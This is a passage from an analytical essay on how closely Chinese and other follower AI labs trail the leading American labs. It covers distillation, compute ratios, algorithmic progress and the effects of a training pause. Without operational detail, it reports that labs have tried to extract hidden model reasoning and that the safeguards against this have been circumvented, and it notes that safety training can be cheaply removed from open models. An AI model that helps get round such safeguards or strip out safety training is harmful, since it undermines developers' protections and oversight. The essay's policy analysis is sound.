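All these measurements count from release dates, which usually understates the gap. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after that release, but 23 months after GPT-4 finished training. Cloutier and colleagues think this bias has since shrunk. They suppose that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean 114 days passed before it released Fable 5, the version for ordinary customers.

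Followers also wait before releasing their models, so the correction to add to the measured gap is the leader's delay minus the follower's. If a leader waits three months before release and a follower waits one, a measured gap of four months is really six. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in America could account for about a month of the difference in delays.

A second bias works in the opposite direction and tends to make the gap on private benchmarks look bigger than it is. People who run these benchmarks don't want to send their secret questions to a Chinese company, so they often test Chinese models through other firms that host the weights and promise to keep no data. A hosting firm may set the model up slightly wrong, so that it does worse than its developer intended, and such faults are hard to spot from outside.

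CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it controlled, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That check rules out a gross error, but it could miss a fault that affects only long tasks with tools. Such a fault is unlikely to explain most of an eight-month gap.

### What small teams can reproduce

Most of the followers in these measurements are companies with thousands of chips. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of K2.6. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, the final run would have cost about $8 million. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add a lot more.

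In early 2025, university groups appeared to do the same kind of thing for very little money. A Stanford team trained a reasoning model called s1 in 26 minutes on 16 chips for less than $50, and it beat o1-preview on some competition mathematics. A Berkeley group spent about $450 on a similar model, Sky-T1. Newspapers compared these sums with OpenAI's budget.

But the Stanford team started from a finished 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had given away, and trained it on 1,000 worked solutions collected from one of Google's models. For $50, the team reproduced only the last step of a process whose earlier steps had cost other people millions, and only for a narrow range of problems, mostly in mathematics. The result still matters because a small group that wants to give an open model a new skill, or remove its safety training, also needs only the last step.

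Olmo 3 gives a better idea of what it costs to build a model from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released it in November 2025 along with the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model, so that others could repeat the work. The largest version has 32 billion parameters and took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The institute said the model performed almost as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, which was seven months old by then and had never been at the frontier.

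A small team can afford the whole process only for much older capabilities. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He retrained it for $672 in 2024 and reached the same level for about $73 in early 2026, using a single rented machine for three hours. By then GPT-2 was seven years old and useful only as an exercise.

### From the data centre to a gaming card

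Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, even in the compressed format that Moonshot distributes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights would take 49 of them. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips to run K3, and Mozilla lists a recommended set-up of 64 or more.

Smaller open models lag further behind. On Mozilla's chart from September 2026, the best model overall scored about 63, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, and the best open model that fits on one chip scored 40. The four-month gap in Mozilla's report applies to people who use open models through a hosting company, which can watch for misuse and close an account. Someone who wants to avoid that oversight has to own or rent the hardware to run the model, or settle for a weaker one.

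In August 2025 Epoch estimated that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate relied largely on public tests, and small models may benefit more than large ones from training on questions similar to those in the tests. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and fits on such a card once compressed. By late November 2026 it had scored 20 on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index, as had Inkling 2 Mini, a new model from the American company Thinking Machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nobody can run at home, scored more than twice as high, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than three times as high.

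## How far followers depend on the leaders

Analysts measured all of those gaps while the leaders were still advancing. A Chinese lab that is six months behind today can query the newest American models, read about their methods and hire people who worked on them. If the leading labs stopped training, followers could still use today's models and papers, but they would lose whatever they gain from new American work. How much they would slow down depends mostly on the size of that gain.

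### How one model teaches another

Of the ways followers depend on leaders, distillation has the most evidence. A lab sends many prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems, to a stronger model (the teacher) and records the replies. It discards replies that fail a check, for example because the program crashes. Then it trains a model it has already pretrained (the student) to produce the remaining replies word by word, much as pretraining teaches a model to continue a web page. The lab can target particular skills by choosing the prompts (CNAS 2026).

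A student model trained on a teacher's solutions can skip the failed attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model can't learn to solve a hard problem until it has found a solution by trial and error. For example, if a model succeeds once in 200 tries, it needs about 200 attempts to produce one solution, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two. The student also sees every step of the solution, whereas a checker in reinforcement learning often scores only the final answer. According to Hindustan Times, American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, so a student can skip more work than it could two years ago.

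Distillation originally meant something a little different. Before writing each word, a model gives every possible next word *w* a probability *p*(*w*). In the original method, the student sees all of the teacher's probabilities and adjusts its own, *q*(*w*), to minimise

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*).

A customer usually sees only the word the teacher picked, so training minimises −log *q*(*w*) for that word alone. If the teacher would write "so" 60% of the time and "hence" 40%, the original method gives the student both probabilities in a single example, while a student trained only on the text needs many examples to estimate them. With enough examples, both methods push the student towards the same probabilities. An outsider therefore needs more data than someone with the teacher's weights, but can learn the same things.

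### What R1 taught smaller models

DeepSeek tried distillation on a small scale by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1. At around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per example, that makes about 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions developers use for pretraining. Epoch AI gives the results in its April 2026 analysis. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond tests difficult science. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more in total.

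| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored 4.5 points below R1 on MATH but 22.4 points below it on GPQA. The smallest student scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

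Epoch AI estimates that, with distillation, the students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach their GPQA scores and multiple orders of magnitude less to reach their MATH scores. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can learn a method from worked solutions, but GPQA's science questions also require facts, and small models store fewer of them.

Results on the MATH benchmark alone suggest that distillation could let a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute match them, but Epoch AI found smaller compute savings in broader examples. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods used, so sixfold is an upper limit on what it saved. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and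 people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller but doesn't close it. It would also be surprised if a model distilled from one a hundred times larger could keep the same broad set of skills.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs a lab can obtain and partly on the compute available for training. A university with far fewer chips than Alibaba would end up with a much weaker model, even if it collected the same replies.

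### From chips to months

ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both use an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP starts from an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in computing power, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates, from evidence such as the R1 experiment, that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. 80,000 Hours compares this effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

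These numbers fit a simple formula:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(*R*/*m*),

where *R* is the American compute advantage and *m* is the factor by which distillation stretches the followers' compute. Each doubling of *R* adds 3.25 months. With *R* = 16 and no distillation (*m* = 1), the lead is 13 months. With *m* = 4 it is 6.5 months, which is close to the seven months that Epoch AI measures on average.

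But the match depends heavily on the 16-to-1 ratio, and the formula gives very different leads for other estimates. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) put the advantage at about 10 to 1 in another IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave America 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, or about 5.3 to 1.

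| American compute advantage | Source | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation is worth 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | IFP, as used by ChinaTalk | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |
| 10 | Fist and colleagues | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 7 | Freedom Frequency | 9.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 5.3 | Just Security | 7.8 months | 1.3 months |

If the true ratio were 5.3, compute alone would account for a lead of 7.8 months. The measured gap is seven months, so distillation would explain less than one month of it. However, the Federal Reserve figure covers whole countries, including a lot of computing power outside the frontier labs. The IFP figure is more relevant here because it compares the labs themselves.

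The conversion from compute to months is just as uncertain. If a 16-fold advantage lasts 13 months, followers' effective compute (chips and better methods together) must grow about 13-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the author averages the data. At 60-fold a year, the same advantage would last about eight months. But some of that improvement probably comes from distillation, because many of the models that match old scores with less compute learned from bigger ones. Without distillation, followers would improve more slowly and the lead would last longer, so the 13-month estimate could be too long or too short.

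*m* is also a guess. If distillation only doubled the followers' effective compute, it would recover about three months. If it multiplied their effective compute by six, the upper limit from Olmo 3, it would recover more than eight months. In the R1 experiment, the students were ordinary models learning to reason at length for the first time. Chinese labs now have good reasoning models, which may learn less from a new teacher than those students did.

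Fist and colleagues reach a similar figure by another route. They put the American lead at about eight months and say that countering distillation could add about seven more, which they attribute to an American industry estimate. But that makes a lead of 15 months from a tenfold advantage, where the formula gives less than 11. The two IFP estimates therefore agree on what distillation is worth while disagreeing about how much of a lead compute buys. (The American industry also wants the government to crack down on distillation.)

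ChinaTalk suspects, based on how long American labs hold models back, that Chinese labs are really nine months behind. If so, subtracting nine from 13 leaves only four months to attribute to distillation. A range of roughly three to eight months seems fair, and "about half the gap" is a reasonable summary as long as nobody treats it as precise.

### What the labs say they caught

In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence that Chinese companies were collecting their models' outputs on a large scale. Anthropic's account was the most detailed. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be attempts at distillation. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, call the accounts fraudulent. According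 to ChinaTalk, MiniMax made roughly 13 million of the interactions and concentrated on programming by AI agents.

Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers. Five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and Alibaba collected 151 million of them. ChinaTalk says Alibaba's campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks, and Xiaomi collected customers' programming sessions.

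Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges, assuming about 10,000 tokens in each. That is 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. On the same assumption, the 180 million messages in the September report would contain 1.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic counted the exchanges and messages itself, relying on its judgement of what each customer was trying to do. An engineer using Claude to write software may send requests very similar to those from a lab trying to copy how Claude writes it.

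OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning from customers and use software to flag suspicious requests. They have also moved to close a loophole, found in August, that had exposed the hidden reasoning. Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer, so that failed attempts cost money. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and it expects to lose perhaps 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its own testers used to recover the hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

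If those figures hold up, they measure how much less data the distillers get, but not how much less their models learn. Cutting 1.8 trillion tokens by 99% would leave 18 billion, more than four times what DeepSeek used in the R1 experiment. The cut probably does hurt, because copying a frontier model's whole range of skills takes much more data than teaching a small model mathematics, but a lab that loses nine-tenths of its data can limit the damage by keeping the most useful tenth.

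Anthropic expects people to find ways around the safeguards. Hiding the reasoning also protects more when the answer alone is little more than a number, as in a mathematics problem, than when the answer is itself a detailed example, such as a program.

It is too early to look for the effect in Chinese models, because labs could have collected much of the training data for their latest releases before the new measures began. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek now has to deal with the restrictions. The curbs on rented chips arrived at nearly the same time, so it will be difficult to attribute any later slowdown to one or the other.

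### The Chinese side, and the sceptics

China denies the American accusation, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), and several leading Chinese labs say distillation does not explain their progress. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. In late July, Beijing then accused American companies of copying Chinese models and threatened trade retaliation, La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) reports.

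Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American companies have recast distillation, a widely accepted industry technique, as theft. The technique is common. CNAS notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI sells tools for it. The American labs object to how the Chinese companies got the data, because the labs' terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. Toner describes breaking those terms as a contractual violation, which is much milder than theft.

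The evidence on how much distillation helps followers is less clear than the accusations suggest. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that distillation was critical to the success of DeepSeek's R1, on the grounds that R1 often told users it was ChatGPT. But a model can pick up that name from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the web, even if its developer never prompted OpenAI's models.

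Epoch AI mentions a subtler test, which compares the words and phrases that different models overuse. The results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. The author isn't sure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on data from DeepSeek.

Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, called the distillation campaigns serious but said they don't fully explain how Chinese labs built world-class models. He thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. Bahrad Sokhansanj wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they adopt new restrictions. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that some observers took the release of Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese companies no longer simply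 copy American systems.

Distillation may also raise test scores more than ability. In a memo that ASIS International describes, Kratsios warned of products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. Kimi K3 entered one general ranking in third place, but Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British assessment put it about six months behind in cyber skills. If some of followers' gains from distillation appear only on tests, followers depend on American models less than the scores imply and are also further behind.

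### Ideas, data, people and stolen weights

Followers can also learn about the leaders' methods from written accounts or in conversation. The transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. The AI Futures Project says algorithmic secrets leak easily, which is one reason it doubts that America or China could get far ahead on methods alone. If the leaders stopped, followers could still spend months catching up on methods that had already leaked, but after that there would be few new ones to learn about.

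A follower that knows a method still has to train a model. Epoch AI gives the example of a three-month training run, during which a leader that keeps working pulls further ahead. During a pause, the follower can spend those three months training without falling further behind.

Sometimes followers only need to know that something can be done. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. DeepSeek had been considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. Within months of OpenAI announcing o1, several labs had their own reasoning models, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. If the leaders paused, they would stop showing what is possible, and some followers would spend a year on the wrong projects.

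Followers also save money on data. Specialist companies sell training environments, sets of tasks with a way of checking the results. Frontier labs pay a premium for the newest ones, and ChinaTalk says the sellers often offer them more widely, at much lower prices, a few months later. In its hypothetical example, a lab that waits pays a tenth of the price for the same training. During a pause, existing environments would keep getting cheaper. But if the leaders stopped buying, the sellers would lose the customers who pay for new environments, and followers would have to pay for them or build their own.

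The leading labs generally attract staff more strongly than their followers do. Epoch AI says junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Wang adds that American labs attract Chinese researchers with more compute as well as higher pay. A pause might reverse some of this, since researchers who want to train bigger models would have a reason to move to a lab that still does. Their knowledge would also go out of date more slowly, because their old employer would have paused. Staff who move could therefore spread more capabilities to followers during a pause than they do now.

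Stealing a leader's model weights gives a follower the largest immediate gain. Fist and colleagues list protecting model weights among the best ways to preserve America's lead, because a successful theft could quickly erase it. A thief can run the model unmonitored and distil it using the full output probabilities, which ordinary customers never see. But the weights don't include the training data or code, so they help much less with building the next model. During a pause, there would be no newer model to steal, but thieves would have more time to steal the best existing one before it was surpassed.

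Epoch AI doubts that borrowing ideas from other companies can make up for having a tenth of their compute. It cites research on other industries, which found that a 10% rise in R&D at firms working on similar technology raises a company's market value by 2–3%. This benefit is sizeable but does not replace a company's own research.

### What followers invent

MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that they still have to do research despite borrowing ideas. The experiments also show that they know how to do research, which matters more if the leaders pause.

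DeepSeek is responsible for two of the best-known Chinese inventions. One, multi-head latent attention, compresses the notes a model keeps on the text it has already read, so that long documents take up less memory. The other, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Earlier methods typically trained a second model to judge how well an attempt was going. GRPO has the model try the same problem several times and compares the scores. If the attempts score *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the weight on attempt *i* is

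(*r*ᵢ − mean of all *r*) / standard deviation of all *r*.

Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed and each success scores 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and does not require a second model.

Chinese labs lead the world in research on making models more efficient, according to AI Under Heaven. Their shortage of chips gives them good reason to pursue it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek also had the advantage of knowing that OpenAI had already succeeded.

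The leaders can use these inventions too. ChinaTalk says that Chinese inventions spill over to American labs and that American innovations far outnumber them. While both sides are working, an idea that doubles everyone's efficiency still leaves a lab with ten times the compute at a tenfold advantage. Some methods work better in larger training runs and so help the leaders more. Chinese inventions have therefore done less to close the gap than their quality would suggest.

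During a pause, the leading labs can't benefit from better training methods because they aren't training. Each improvement a follower invents, or reads about in another Chinese lab's paper, then brings it closer to the leaders or puts it further ahead of them. Chinese labs' record of keeping up understates how fast they could move alone in one respect, because the leaders could also use new methods to improve, and overstates it in another, because the record includes the help Chinese labs now get from American models.

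### When the teacher stops improving

Followers could still learn from a paused lab's model for a while. On the IFP numbers, a Chinese lab would reach today's American level in about 13 months without distillation, and in about half that time with it. But as the Chinese model approaches the American model's level, it learns less from each reply. In the simplest case, it then stays at that level until month 13, when the lab's own chips and methods would have brought it there anyway, and then passes the frontier, like the waiting follower in the earlier calculation.

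Real followers could probably get past the teacher's level somewhat sooner. A lab can keep only the teacher's correct answers, so that the student doesn't copy its mistakes. It can also learn mathematics from one company's model and programming from another's, and end up with a better all-round model than either. Most importantly, it can go on to reinforcement learning. In the invented example, distillation raises the student's success rate from one in 200 tries to nearly half. That student will also do better on the next, harder problem, so its own reinforcement learning starts with a much more capable model.

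From then on, the follower has to do what the leaders do now. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher cited by Epoch AI, argues that reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning and can't come from distillation alone. The American labs have far more compute than the follower and use more than half of it for this kind of training. A follower with a tenth as much compute can run fewer attempts and test fewer ideas, so it would probably advance more slowly than the leaders did, unless its supply of chips grew quickly.

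Programming may be an exception. Chinese labs seem to have copied the leaders' models most in this field, which suggests that losing access to them would do the most harm there. But programming is also where they could continue most easily without those models, because a computer can test a program automatically. The models' judgement is harder to replace in fields where answers are difficult or expensive to check, such as legal advice or the choice of a research project. A follower might therefore overtake the paused leaders in programming within months but stay behind them for much longer in those fields.

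ByteDance may provide the first real test of how much distillation matters, since its AI division now has to build its models without distilling other companies' models. If it keeps up with Moonshot and Alibaba over the next year, distillation probably matters less than the American labs say. But ByteDance has more money and chips than most of its Chinese rivals, so its success wouldn't show that DeepSeek or MiniMax could do the same.

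## What improves while the leaders stand still

A follower could still make progress without a newer American model to learn from. Any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach each year, because chips do more computation per dollar and better methods need less computation. Developers also keep finding ways to get better results from models they have already trained. A pause at OpenAI and Anthropic might slow some of these improvements, but it wouldn't stop any of them.

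Better chips explain the smaller part of the fall in training costs. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that training an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. The work AI chips did per dollar doubled about every two years, which accounts for a factor of four. Most of the remaining factor of 50 presumably came from better methods.

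### Three, six or sixty times a year

Researchers call the second part algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less compute a given capability needs each year. The usual figure, a threefold reduction or a halving every eight months, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pretraining, and only up to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar figures, Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold and an estimate of about threefold from a study of falling prices for open models.

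Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a sixfold reduction by a different method. They put every model on one capability scale, the forerunner of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They could then work out *b* for each frontier model and see how fast it rose. With *k* at 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

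Because *k* is in the exponent, a small change in it greatly changes the reduction. Meta's Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and a fourfold reduction, while its Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a twentyfold reduction. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from only twelve models, and their full range runs from no progress to 50-fold.

The highest estimate, MIRI's 16-fold or 60-fold, does not use *k*. For each of a dozen test scores, its author found every model that had reached the score with less compute than any before it, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 2-fold a year at one score and 30,000-fold at the next lower score. The median was 16 and his weighted average was 60. A critic objected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had made later ones look efficient. Without them the median stayed at 16 and the average dropped to 44, so the critic withdrew most of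 the objection. The author's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

These estimates also measure different things. MIRI measured how fast followers catch up, which includes whatever they gain from copying and from knowing that something can be done. Ho and colleagues tried to measure how fast methods improve at the frontier, and left out models they knew to be distilled. Both rates matter in a pause. A follower's cost of reaching the level where the leaders stopped depends on the catch-up rate, and its speed beyond that level depends on the frontier rate. Like the measured gaps, the catch-up rate comes from years when the leaders were still advancing, and training for well-known tests probably inflates it.

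A researcher who worked on some of these estimates reviews all of them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and estimates about tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He adds that his answer might change from one day to the next.

### Repeating a $100 million run

Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run and then stops. If only methods improve, repeating the run to the same standard would cost:

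| Compute needed falls each year by | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.5 million | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | $6.3 million | $0.4 million | $24,000 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $460 | 1.1 years |

If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, the run would cost about as much after two years as training the Allen Institute's largest Olmo 3 model, so a well-funded nonprofit could afford it. If chips also do 1.3 times as much work per dollar each year, the three-year costs fall by another factor of 2.2.

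The table covers only the final training run. Salaries, data and failed experiments cost extra, and they don't get cheaper at the same rate. The table also assumes that the rate holds for three years, which is hard to believe in the bottom row. Karpathy's cheap copies of GPT-2 provide a check on that rate. They imply that the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, with better chips and methods combined. But GPT-2 is a very small model, and small models may have gained less from new methods than large ones.

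### Getting more from a finished model

Some techniques improve a model without another big training run. A developer can give it a web browser or a calculator, have it check its own work, or let it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Epoch AI cites a rough estimate that a single technique applied after pretraining usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that is 0.27 to 0.57 points. The frontier was gaining 0.55 points a year, so one technique could equal 6 to 12 months of progress at that rate.

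That is probably generous, because a technique that works well for mathematics may do nothing for translation, and combining two techniques usually gains less than their separate effects would suggest. Still, the leaders could keep using these techniques during a halt to training, and nobody can stop people from applying them to open-weight models. Peter Barnett of MIRI warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if letting models run for longer makes them dangerous, governments may have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them.

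### Who gains from efficiency

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of capability costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability each year, so the biggest spenders can also build more capable systems and keep their lead.

For example, suppose a leader can spend $1 billion on a training run, a follower $100 million and a small group $1 million, and that efficiency rises sixfold a year. The follower can match the leader's present model in 1.3 years and the small group in 3.9 years. Without a pause, the leader keeps whatever lead over the follower a tenfold larger budget gives it.

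If only the leader stops, the access effect continues. The small group still gets today's best capability in 3.9 years, assuming that methods improve as fast as before. The performance effect also continues for everyone except the leader. The follower catches up after 1.3 years and then reaches capabilities that nobody has had. The leader's unused gains accumulate during the pause, and it can use them when the pause ends.

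The closest thing to a pause that Pilz and colleagues describe is a "performance ceiling". Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little to improve, so smaller developers caught up. Unlike a ceiling, which stops everyone, a pause by the leader means that followers can overtake it.

Pilz and colleagues also hope that leaders will use their better models to defend against misuse of weaker ones. They suggest that if model performance reached a ceiling, leaders could still defend people by running more copies of their models, since they own more chips. Leaders could also do this during a pause.

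### Gains that come with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question the assumption above that a better method is equally useful to everyone. Earlier work had estimated that better methods produced a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations of that period from a small model, singly and together, to measure how much compute each had saved. The changes they tested produced a total gain of less than tenfold, and adding published estimates for those they couldn't test still left the total under 100-fold.

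They then trained models of different sizes and found where much of the rest may have come from. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with model size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extended to the computing budgets of 2023, the measurements imply a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move to transformers and a better rule for how much data to use as a model grows. For small models, they think methods may have improved less than chips did over the decade.

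If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas was the growing benefit of a few old ones as companies bought more chips. They show that the choice of baseline can give a misleading picture of progress. Efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when they compare ever larger transformers of a newer type with an LSTM, but it doesn't rise at all when they compare the same models with ordinary transformers.

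An extreme version appears in the appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). There, capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raise *A* to 40 and leave *T* at 10, and capability is still 100, because the better methods need more compute before they help. A follower aiming at 100 would also still need a *T* of 10. In that world the frozen frontier wouldn't get any cheaper to reach, except through cheaper chips.

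Recent models match older ones with much less compute, so the real world isn't that extreme. The evidence for scale-dependence also has weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments, and Epoch AI objects that they extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. The 2024 study had looked for a similar effect in data on existing models and found it negligible. But methods improved as compute grew in those models, so such data can't easily separate their effects.

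Epoch AI thinks better training data explains a large part of the progress. It can explain, for example, why models had recently improved a good deal without much more training compute. Developers now make much of their data with other models, and during a pause followers would get no newer models from the leaders to use for this.

The cost table is therefore probably most reliable for its first year, when followers are still learning from what the leaders have already done. By the third year, its figures depend on methods nobody has found yet.

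### Whether small labs can find the next method

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas fail in small models but work in large ones. Teaching GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, and a researcher who tried it in 2019 might well have given up. If only the leading labs can afford to test ideas at large scale, pausing them would slow the search for new methods everywhere.

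*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the best evidence against this. It lists 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimates the compute behind the original paper for each. About half of them would still have been possible if researchers had never had more than eight modern AI chips. The transformer, which is Gundlach and colleagues' main example of a method whose benefits come at large scale, was invented using one machine with eight chips far weaker than today's.

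However, Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, and it leaves out failed experiments and most later tests on large models. The compute behind a typical innovation was also rising about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips were getting cheaper. If that growth continued, half of the innovations of 2028 would need more than about 1,000 chips. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past innovations wouldn't have happened if compute had stayed expensive, because nobody would have done the necessary trial and error.

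A thousand chips would be out of reach for most universities but not for DeepSeek or Alibaba. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek's V3 to argue that even the strictest limits on hardware wouldn't stifle progress. A pause at the leading labs would therefore leave plenty of people able to find new methods. It would mainly remove the most expensive tests. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A follower that wanted to know whether an idea worked at the leaders' scale would have to wait for chips or take a gamble.

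No one knows how much this would slow progress, because the biggest spenders have never stopped. The slowdown is a reason to set *r*, the follower's speed past the frozen frontier, below 1 in the earlier calculation.

Paused leaders might also keep finding better methods themselves without training anything large. Chips that aren't training a new model can run copies of the old one, and those copies could work on new methods if they are able to do AI research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would need some limits on research, and he considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse.

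### The rebound

When a pause ends, the leaders may have more chips, more money and a backlog of ideas. Critics fear that they would use all of these at once, and that AI would end up about where it would have been without the pause. Nora Belrose gave this rebound as one reason to think that ending a pause early would be dangerous.

Ho and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of its size. The frontier gained 0.55 points a year, and better methods alone would have given about 0.30, so growing compute supplied the other 0.25. Suppose that during a pause of *P* months the leaders' methods improve at a fraction *m* of the normal rate, their stock of compute grows at a fraction *c* of the normal rate, and their first new model uses everything they have saved. The delay that lasts is then

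*P* × (1 − (0.30*m* + 0.25*c*)/0.55) months.

| During a 12-month pause | Recovered in the first new model | Delay that lasts |
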